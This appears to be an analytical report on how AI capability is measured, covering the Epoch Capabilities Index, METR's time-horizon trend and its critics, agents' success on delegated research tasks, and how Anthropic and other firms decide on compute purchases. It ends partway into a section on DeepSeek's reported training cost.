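The same ten points can mean a large improvement on one benchmark and a small one on another. Epoch's example uses WeirdML, a test of machine-learning skills on unusual problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual pattern puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The first two rows below are Epoch's, and the other two follow from the formula.

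| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 160 | 76% | 96% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

When a model's ECI score rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises by 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI. An increase from 160 to 170 adds 12 points on WeirdML and 3 on ARC-AGI. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% requires an ECI increase of about 35 points for WeirdML and 13 for ARC-AGI.

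In Epoch's statistical model, a ten-point increase always multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor, which is 2.2 for WeirdML and 8.2 for ARC-AGI. The factor is constant because of the formula Epoch chose, and capability itself still has no natural scale.

Scores on particular tests make the scale easier to interpret. Epoch AI relates an earlier version of the index to three mathematics benchmarks. GPT-4, with an ECI of about 126, already scored 92% on a set of school word problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 were 20 points apart on the index. On mock papers for a selective American high-school competition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% and GPT-5 scored 87%. On FrontierMath, which is much harder, they scored 1% and 25%.

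A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. In the same data, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with an ECI of 138.6 scored 73% on the competition papers, while a configuration of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an ECI of 138.1 scored 36%. Someone choosing between them for mathematics couldn't see this difference from the ECI alone.

The most practical way to interpret a gap between scores may be to convert it into time. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a ten-point gap is about eight and a half months of frontier progress.

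### A change of pace in 2024

The best capability score hardly rose in the year after GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. The next record holder, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 in February 2024. Since the first reasoning models, the best score has risen at a nearly constant rate, from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Epoch AI tested whether the pace of progress had changed, using data up to December 2025. The best score rose almost twice as fast in the last two years of the data as in the two years before, and the fitted trend sped up by 90% in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% in October 2024.

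April 2024 was five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so if the date is right, reasoning, the usual explanation, can't be the whole cause. But the date could easily be wrong, because few models set records in this period and the 90% interval for GPT-4 alone runs from 121 to 130.

An acceleration in capability scores also depends on the scale, since spacing the points differently could turn it into steady growth. The time horizon provides a partial check because it uses a different unit. It shows a smaller acceleration, which suggests that progress did speed up in 2024, though how much it sped up depends on the measure.

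### From a stopwatch to a time horizon

METR introduced its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A task's length is the time people take to complete it. To measure this, METR recruits software engineers to attempt each task, typically collects about four attempts per task, and averages the times of those who succeed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyses METR's set of 228 tasks, which include writing a function and training a classifier. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

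METR then gives the same instructions to AI systems and runs each system on each task several times. A program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For each system METR fits a curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

where p is the probability of success, t is the human time, α reflects the system's ability and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by e^β. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which the right-hand side is zero. For the 80% horizon the odds must be 4 to 1, so t has to be smaller by a factor of 2^(1.39/β).

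With β = 0.6, a value chosen here for illustration, that factor is about 5, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of roughly 2.4 hours. Two people can therefore correctly quote very different horizons for the same model.

METR's calculation of the time horizon ignores how long the AI takes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, as many people assume. A model with a 12-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person 12 hours in twenty minutes, and another model might run for two days and achieve nothing.

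At its 50% horizon, a model mostly faces tasks that it either nearly always completes or nearly always fails, rather than tasks with even odds. Nguyen and Fithian compared repeated runs of the same AI on the same task and found that all the runs had the same result in 83% of cases. METR's curves would have predicted about 60% if the runs had been independent. This consistency is useful to an employer who can tell the two kinds of task apart, but task length alone isn't enough to do that.

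### Longer tasks, and what doubling does to a forecast

METR's 2025 paper found that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of recent models. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, or 4.3 months, with an interval of 107 to 161 days.

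Models soon became too capable for that set too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes that in January she predicted the longest time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, more than double the figure for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were hard enough for the model to fail. METR's original chart ended with Claude Mythos in May.

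In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. After two years, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives a horizon about nine times as long as a doubling time of 7 months would. If d is the doubling time in months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(24/d) in two years. The table applies this formula to a starting horizon of 12 hours.

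| Doubling time | Basis | Growth in two years | A 12-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Original trend, 2019–2025 | 11× | 130 hours |
| 4.3 months | Models since 2023, January 2026 task set | 48× | 580 hours |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 100× | 1,200 hours |
| 2.9 months | Models since 2024, January 2026 task set | 300× | 3,600 hours |

In 40-hour work weeks, the results range from about three weeks to nearly two years. The starting horizon adds as much uncertainty as the doubling time. The top of Opus 4.6's interval is 12 times the bottom, and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months takes 13 months to grow that much. Most forecasters who extrapolate from one model's horizon leave this interval out of their calculations, and they should include it.

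All these forecasts concern tasks that a program can score. The November update also included work that needs judgment, and models did badly on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

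A plausible cause of this weakness is that reinforcement learning is much harder to apply when nobody can quickly judge the result, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Developers can use it wherever a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on them.

Models are also improving on this work. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at evaluation design, while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". A model could presumably meet that bar without being useful to METR. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects that it will stay hard to establish trends on tasks like these, so judgment tasks may never have a time horizon as neat as the one for software.

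### Criticisms of the horizon, and METR's replies

Many critics have complained that METR timed real people on too few tasks, and METR largely agrees. The January 2026 set has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and METR had human times for five of them. METR responded to the criticism by adding long tasks, which reduced the uncertainty. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 went from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times with the new set, but METR still called the intervals "very wide".

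In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual engineers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect how fast they double.

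ErnestScribbler also found a bias that makes models look worse than they are. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, so a task that the slower engineers fail appears shorter than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. Another possible bias, still untested, is that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers. If so, the measured times would be too short for the tasks that matter for new models, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

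The choice of tasks matters more to the trend. When METR changed its task set in January 2026, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for selecting them. It considers the new set better and the shift worth accepting. That is a fair defence, but it also means the doubling time depends partly on which tasks METR happened to have.

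METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little improvement, but it must improve much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, which is also a tenfold increase.

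Their version predicts held-out results better than METR's on all twelve measures they used. The largest corrections are to old models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. They do not dispute the exponential growth. Their warning about the future matters more for forecasts, because nobody knows whether difficulty rises steadily with length among tasks that take a week or a month. If difficulty again barely rises with length in that range, horizons would jump without much progress in the models, and if it rises steeply, horizons would stall.

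An odd result from the same analysis partly supports METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted each system's estimated ability, rescaled but not converted into time, the points were almost identical to METR's published horizons. The chart may therefore be a good measure of general software ability, much like the ECI, even though its axis is labeled in hours.

Nathan Witkin objects to what people conclude from the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that the benchmark covers software engineering, yet people share the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Investors use the chart too. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about a rapid path to superintelligence, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

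Evidence from other kinds of work supports Witkin's caution. METR tried the method on video understanding and found that the time a task takes humans was only weakly related to AI success. Nguyen and Fithian also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found the same weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If long tasks are not reliably harder than short ones in some field, a time horizon for that field has little meaning. METR has responded by widening its tests, but the poor results on judgment tasks support the objection more than they rebut it.

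### What happens when employees delegate

Unlike METR, AI companies can observe how often agents finish work that somebody wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

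"Under human direction" matters in that definition. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents still needed frequent human input on difficult tasks. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. Agents rarely did high-level planning.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded without help 46% of the time, up from 23% in March. According to Newsroom America's summary, OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and simpler to verify.

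The average success rate covers very different kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. The success rate also leaves out cost, even though OpenAI's heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day on computation for coding agents.

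The 46% success rate covers only tasks that employees chose to delegate, so it isn't the share of research that OpenAI has automated. Employees presumably keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to do badly. As agents improve, people hand over harder tasks, which holds the success rate down. An agent that needs help can still be useful, for example if it asks one question and then saves its user three hours.

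Epoch AI's November 2026 trial set a higher bar, the institute's own standard for employees, and even the two systems with the highest ECI scores fell short of it. This is one small institute's standard, and a system that falls below it can still be a great help. But an ECI near the top of the scale evidently doesn't mean that a model can replace a research employee, even at the organisation that computes the index.

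### Is the gap really 33-fold?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) tries to measure the difference between tests and work by comparing the 80% horizons that benchmarks imply with 80% horizons derived from data on work inside OpenAI and Google. METR's original chart stops in May, so Naam estimates newer models' horizons from their ECI scores. For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the work-based horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The ratios are larger for the *AI 2027* scenario, at 111 and 114.

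Naam's other figures allow these ratios to be converted into times. The benchmark estimate for the best model available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which Naam gives as 133 times OpenAI's central figure and 177 times Google's. The real 80% horizon is therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam took Google's data from its model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark horizons for the companies' own models would then be between six and seven hours.

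Naam lists three objections from critics, and the most serious concerns impossible tasks. METR removes tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring, but nobody does this for an employee's requests, some of which no one could complete as written. If 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall. With the illustrative slope of 0.6 from earlier, this alone makes the 80% horizon five times shorter, so Naam's 33 falls to about 7. If 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed on only 80%, so a real one would have no 80% horizon.

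The same 15% of impossible tasks would shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of only 1.5. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of two to three hours on real work. If the benchmark's 80% horizon is 6.6 hours, its 50% horizon would be about 33 hours on the same slope, or 11 to 16 times as long as the one on real work. This calculation is rough, but it shows that a good part of the 33-fold gap at 80% comes from choosing that standard.

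Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies Naam measured. Anthropic has published less about its agents' success rates, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But such a lead would not change Naam's ratios, because he compares each company's models with its own work. It could only show that Anthropic's gap is smaller. A 33-fold lead in time horizon would also put Anthropic about 18 months ahead at the current doubling time, but in September its best public model was two ECI points behind OpenAI's.

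The choice of index is an even weaker objection, because ordinary errors in the ECI are too small to matter much here. The ECI rises by 14 points a year and the time horizon doubles about 3.3 times a year, so one doubling corresponds to roughly 4 points. An error of 3 points in a model's ECI would change its estimated horizon by a factor of 1.6. To explain a factor of 33, the ECI would have to be wrong by about 21 points, which is more than the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The conversion could still fail in other ways, particularly for models beyond the range of METR's original tasks.

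The difference in how METR and OpenAI measure human time may matter more than either of the previous two issues. METR times engineers on tasks that are new to them. OpenAI estimates how long a task would take a person, who may well be a researcher familiar with the code. If an outsider would need three times as long, a two-hour task at OpenAI is a six-hour task by METR's standard, and the gap shrinks by a factor of three. If 15% of the tasks are also impossible, Naam's 33 would fall to about 2.

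Naam is right that benchmark horizons overstate what agents reliably do unassisted, and OpenAI's own comparison also suggests this. But the 33 and 41 are not safe correction factors. Dividing METR's horizons by 33 to plan staffing, for example, would rely on an assumption about impossible tasks that nobody has checked.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecast. The success rates on two-to-four-hour tasks suggest faster progress. They rose from 23% to 46% in roughly eight months, which multiplies the odds of success by 2.9. With a slope of 0.6, that is about 1.7 doublings of the time horizon, or one every four to five months, not far from METR's pace. A flatter slope would imply faster growth. Both observations can be correct if impossible or badly specified tasks limit the success rate, because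 better agents would then complete many more long tasks while the 80% horizon barely rose. OpenAI could test this by recording which failed tasks a human colleague later finished.

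## How do AI companies decide how much computing power to buy?

AI companies order computing power to match forecasts of customer demand, which they often have to make years ahead. Scaling laws give them reason to expect a bigger training run to produce a better model, but companies can't use these laws to work out their future revenue. The most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which published a prospectus in October 2026 to sell shares. By November it had committed to spending about $900 billion by 2045, mostly on compute.

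### What ten times the compute buys

In a scaling law, the part of a model's prediction error that training can remove is the reducible loss. It falls as a power of training compute C:

reducible loss = k × C^(−α)

The 2020 paper that made these laws famous put α at about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Cutting the remaining reducible loss by another 11% takes ten times as much compute again. The table assumes that the first run costs $100 million and that chips never get cheaper.

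| Training compute | Reducible loss remaining | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | $100 million |
| 10× | 89% | $1 billion |
| 100× | 79% | $10 billion |
| 1,000× | 71% | $100 billion |

Actual costs rise more slowly than computing power. Frontier training compute has recently grown 5× a year, and its cost 3.5× a year. At those rates, compute grows tenfold in 17 months while its cost grows about sixfold. Better methods reduce the cost further.

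Halving the reducible loss takes about a million times as much compute if the exponent is 0.05, but about 1,700 times as much if it is 0.093, the value that Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues fitted for Transformers.

Scaling laws are useful for planning mainly because models follow them closely. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that it had predicted the model's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A company can therefore use small runs to check whether a large one is likely to work technically before paying for it.

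Anthropic's founders believed in this approach early. Four of the seven co-wrote the 2020 paper, and *Understanding Anthropic* (Hobart, 2026) describes the company as one big bet on scaling laws. In an interview quoted by Contrary Research, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled that the group that left OpenAI thought there was almost no end to the gains from adding compute. This belief explains why Anthropic wanted a lot of compute, but not why it ordered $900 billion of it rather than $300 billion.

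### Why a predictable loss doesn't predict revenue

Pretraining loss is an average over many tokens, and it doesn't directly measure what customers pay for. A programmer, for example, wants code that runs, which may depend on a handful of tokens. A small fall in loss can make a useless tool useful, or make no difference to customers.

Revenue also depends on factors other than model quality, so a company can improve its model and still lose sales if a rival improves faster or charges less. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, reports Anthropic's estimate that its own price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. The profile also reports that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released a competing legal product.

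Anthropic's recent sales show that revenue growth is only loosely connected to measured gains in AI capability. Its revenue grew by 48% in the last quarter of 2025, then by 132%, 144% and 47% in the first three quarters of 2026. Sustained for a year, growth of 144% a quarter would multiply revenue by about 35, while growth of 47% would multiply it by less than five. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a nearly constant rate over roughly the same period, so nobody could have predicted the slowdown from it.

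Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the weak third quarter to a strong competing model from OpenAI, Anthropic models that users disliked, worries about how one model retained customers' data, and possibly the summer. Hobart dates the earlier surge to the end of 2025, when Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, became popular. Better models surely helped make it popular, but a planner in 2024 couldn't have predicted from a loss curve when that would happen.

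### Ordering before the demand exists

A company that wants a large amount of computing power in two years has to arrange it now, because the chips, the data center and often the power supply take time to build. Suppose a company has $10 billion in annual revenue and expects it to grow 4× a year, reaching $160 billion in two years. It plans to spend half of that on compute, so it orders $80 billion worth. If revenue grows 2.5× a year instead, it will reach only $62.5 billion, which is 39% of the planned amount and less than the compute bill.

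| Actual growth per year | Revenue after two years | Share of plan | Compute bill as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | $160 billion | 100% | 50% |
| 3× | $90 billion | 56% | 89% |
| 2.5× | $62.5 billion | 39% | 128% |
| 2× | $40 billion | 25% | 200% |

A company that orders too much computing power can be unable to pay for it out of sales even if it grows 2.5× a year, which would be exceptional in almost any other industry. It is just as easy to order too little. If a company orders for growth of 2.5× a year and demand grows 4× a year, it can serve only 39% of demand after two years.

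Amodei said at a conference in December 2025 that ordering too little computing power could send customers to competitors, while ordering too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). He said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks possible.

That is more cautious than it may sound. Operations researchers have a standard rule, known as the newsvendor rule, for ordering stock before demand is known. The buyer should plan for the percentile of demand given by

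cost of a missing unit / (cost of a missing unit + cost of a surplus unit)

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute. If we crudely assume that every extra dollar of compute would earn the same, spending a dollar too little costs $1.08 in lost profit, and spending a dollar too much costs $1. Under the rule, the company should then plan for the 52nd percentile of the forecast, which is roughly the middle. A buyer who plans for the 10th percentile is acting as if spending a dollar too much costs nine times as much as spending a dollar too little.

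A young company has good reasons to act that way, because surplus compute can bankrupt it, while a shortage only slows it down. It can also make up part of a shortage later by renting computers at short notice, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that $5.0 billion of short-term compute had cost "significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic didn't disclose the premium, but a 13% premium would have equalled the whole $567 million operating loss.

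A company can plan well and still take a loss of this kind. If it orders for the 10th percentile of forecast demand, it should expect to run short about nine times in ten.

Leaders of other companies have weighed these risks differently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X in November 2025 that having too little computing power was a more serious and more likely risk for OpenAI than having too much. He put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and accepted that the company should fail if it got this badly wrong. Sundar Pichai of Google told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than that of investing too much, because Google could find other uses for surplus machines. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that he expected the industry to build too much and looked forward to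 leasing capacity more cheaply in 2027 and 2028.

The companies disagree mostly because their businesses differ, rather than because they view AI progress differently. Google can use spare chips for search or rent them to others, so a surplus would cost it much less than it would cost Anthropic. Altman's position doesn't fit this pattern, since OpenAI has no comparable way to absorb a surplus, but he was also defending commitments he had already made.

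### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the document that American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October and amended it several times in November. A prospectus is unusually good evidence about a company's finances, because the company can face lawsuits for false figures. It is weaker evidence about motives, because Anthropic wrote it partly to attract buyers and partly to list every risk that shareholders might later complain about.

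Anthropic wrote that its ability to build and run frontier models depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes the company's worry that its suppliers could put their own needs first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide much of Anthropic's capacity and sell competing AI products, so the company has a reason to sign long contracts that is unrelated to any measure of AI progress.

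The financial case for buying more computing power depends mostly on the ratio of compute expense to revenue. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports from the filing that Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents. Compute expense quadrupled between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but revenue grew almost 15-fold.

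According to Sacra, the ratio rose again in the third quarter, to 58 cents. Both numbers include the compute Anthropic uses for both research and serving customers, so they don't measure the profit on each sale. A company could improve the ratio for a while by doing less research.

Reports of Anthropic's total commitments differ widely. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) gave $518 billion in September, before the filing was public. Three different estimates were based on the October filing. Forlini counted $542 billion to $567 billion, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted up to $750 billion including chip leases, and Parekh and Mowshowitz both gave about $800 billion. The 2 November amendment stated a total of $895.4 billion, and the 10 November amendment raised it to $900.9 billion. Much of the spread reflects which leases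 each writer included, so these figures do not show that Anthropic nearly doubled its orders in two months.

Anthropic's payments are spread over many years. EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, with nearly all the rest due between 2031 and 2045. At the end of September the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice the first year's payments.

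If Anthropic wants compute to stay at 58 cents per dollar of revenue, then with a first-year bill of $70.7 billion it needs about $122 billion in revenue over those twelve months. Revenue would have to grow by 25% every quarter to reach that, or about 2.4× in a year. That is well below its growth rate in any recent quarter, which fits what Amodei said about planning for a low scenario. Renting extra compute at short notice would raise the revenue needed.

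The greater danger is that Anthropic has committed to paying its suppliers, while its customers have made no comparable promise. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it. Kahn notes that about 80% of first-half revenue came from businesses paying for what they used, and that many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue it had not yet earned, or 1.5% of what it had promised its suppliers.

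Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. It has also spread its orders over several suppliers and kinds of chip, and built software that moves work between them. These measures don't protect it from a general fall in demand.

### Buying compute for automated researchers

Another reason to buy compute, according to Anthropic's prospectus, is that AI systems now do part of the company's research. Mowshowitz interprets "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that wants the effort stopped, notes in its statement *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that, according to the filing,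 Claude writes over 90% of its own code.

Hiring limits how fast a company can expand research done by people, but a company that uses AI agents can add more of them by adding chips. Automating research therefore shifts some spending from wages to compute. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the trend toward automation leads to a system that designs its own successor only "given enough compute". If research can be automated this way, a forecast of customer demand will understate how much compute the company wants, because its own research will also need it.

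The measures behind the plan are rough. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship 8× as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025, but according to the Future of Life Institute, METR estimates that AI has sped up development at the company by a factor of nearly 2. The amount of code shipped is easy to count but is a poor guide to research speed.

In its November amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own safety rules. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on the amendment, Anthropic based this statement on internal estimates and expectations for future models, and no existing model has met the definition. Anthropic also disclosed that it had once noticed a large speed-up in its own research too late.

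A company that missed such a speed-up can't have been using a precise measure of it to set its orders at the time. It may still have ordered more because it believed in automated research. IT之家 also reports the sceptics' point that a prospectus is advertising as well as disclosure. A claim to be close to self-improving AI does appeal to some investors.

### GPT-5 and the return on each kind of training

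Measurements have a more direct influence on how companies divide the compute they have already bought. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after its largest pretraining run until then. GPT-5 followed in August and used less training compute.

Epoch AI's explanation is that post-training had begun to improve models more per unit of added compute than pretraining did. An example shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 unit for post-training, and that a tenfold increase in either improves the model by about the same amount. The increase takes 900 extra units for pretraining but only 9 for post-training. The developer should therefore put almost all its extra compute into post-training until the two are of similar size, when post-training loses this advantage.

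Benchmark scores from the time also support this conclusion. On a difficult American high-school mathematics competition, OpenAI reported 37% for GPT-4.5 and 87% for o3-mini, a much cheaper reasoning model. Pretraining loss would not have shown this difference, because it measures a model before reinforcement learning begins. A company that relied only on pretraining loss would have kept building bigger models when reinforcement learning was the better investment.

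OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but every attempt at a problem during reinforcement learning takes more compute on a larger model. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI had limited time and compute for experiments while its rivals were releasing models, so a smaller base model let it go further with post-training. A smaller model is also cheaper to run. OpenAI charged developers $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5 and $10 for GPT-5.

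Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary because post-training would soon need a lot of compute too. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### What outsiders can and can't work out

Outsiders can estimate total compute spending quite well. Epoch AI estimates that it grows about 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. The Anthropic estimate is close to the 4.3× growth in the company's accounts, where compute expense rose from $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $18.8 billion in the same period of 2026.

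If both rates continued, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would rise by a third each year and double in about two and a half years. This is weak evidence about which company is more confident in AI progress, because Anthropic started from a smaller base and could afford to catch up as its revenue rose faster than its compute bill.

The commitments are also weak evidence of what Anthropic expects later in the decade. They average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. If spending grew 4× a year from the third quarter's rate, it would pass that level in about nine months. Anthropic has therefore either planned for much slower growth or not yet bought most of the capacity it will want. Mowshowitz assumes that it will need more, but the figures are also consistent with demand leveling off.

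It is even harder to tell which measurements influenced an order. No company has published a rule that ties chip purchases to a particular loss, benchmark score or time horizon. In the terms used earlier, the measurements support these decisions but don't trigger them. Scaling laws probably come closest to a trigger inside a training run, where engineers can use them to choose a model's size or to stop a run that is going badly. Revenue forecasts and available finance look much more important for multi-year contracts, and companies keep both mostly secret.

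Lenders and suppliers also influence how much computing power a company can buy. Epoch AI describes how Anthropic finances one large order of Google's chips. A separate company borrows money to buy the equipment, leases it to Anthropic for five years, and repays the debt from the lease payments. The chipmaker Broadcom provides limited support, and the lenders can claim the equipment if Anthropic stops paying. The size of such an order depends on what lenders will accept as well as on what Anthropic's researchers think the chips can do.

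Google, Amazon and Microsoft each invest in Anthropic, buy from it, supply it and compete with it, which makes its spending on computing power even harder to interpret. Anthropic's promise to spend $121.3 billion with Google may reflect a forecast of demand, the terms of an investment, or a wish to secure chips before a competitor does. Only Anthropic's internal forecasts, with their dates and the orders that followed, could show how much each of these mattered.

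## How do investors use AI progress measures?

Investors mostly use measures of AI progress as a reason to buy shares in AI companies and the businesses that supply their computing power. There is plenty of evidence that investors watch these measures, but much less that the measures move prices. The two best-documented cases ended in large losses. In January 2025, a training cost that many people misread helped take about $590 billion off the value of the chipmaker Nvidia in one day. In July 2026, a hedge fund built on trends in compute and efficiency lost two thirds of its value in a month, even though its founder had been right about much of AI's progress.

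### The chart on Wall Street

The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of an April 2026 New York Times article, describes METR's time-horizon chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. It repeats a remark that the chart is holding up the global stock market, and calls this perhaps only a slight exaggeration. But the article names no investor who bought or sold anything because of the chart, so it is evidence only that investors pay attention to it. The article also describes the time horizon as the length of task that an agent completes "reliably", but METR's main figure is the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of success.

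Chris Painter, METR's president, and Joel Becker, who works on its evaluation methods, explained the chart that month on Odd Lots, a Bloomberg finance podcast. According to a summary of the episode, Odd Lots' *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they stressed that the tasks come from software engineering and machine-learning research. They also said that the 80% horizon runs roughly eight months behind the 50% one. A business may care more about the 80% figure, because somebody has to check the work of an agent that often fails. The hours also don't convert directly into wages, since they probably overstate how long an expert would take, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

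METR doesn't court investors, but Painter thinks it is better for everyone to see the chart than for only a few people to have the information. On the podcast, Painter and Becker also made an argument that would appeal to data center investors. They saw little reason to expect a slowdown, because AI companies' research compute had grown about as fast as capability and much of the spending through 2027 and 2028 was already committed.

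For an investor, this argument is partly circular. Capability rises partly because companies buy more compute with investors' money, and investors provide that money partly because capability is rising. If investors lost confidence, the trend they were relying on could slow down too. They couldn't predict that slowdown from the chart, because it shows the results of past spending.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

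In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones. The report gave a training cost of $5.576 million, which came from a simple multiplication:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

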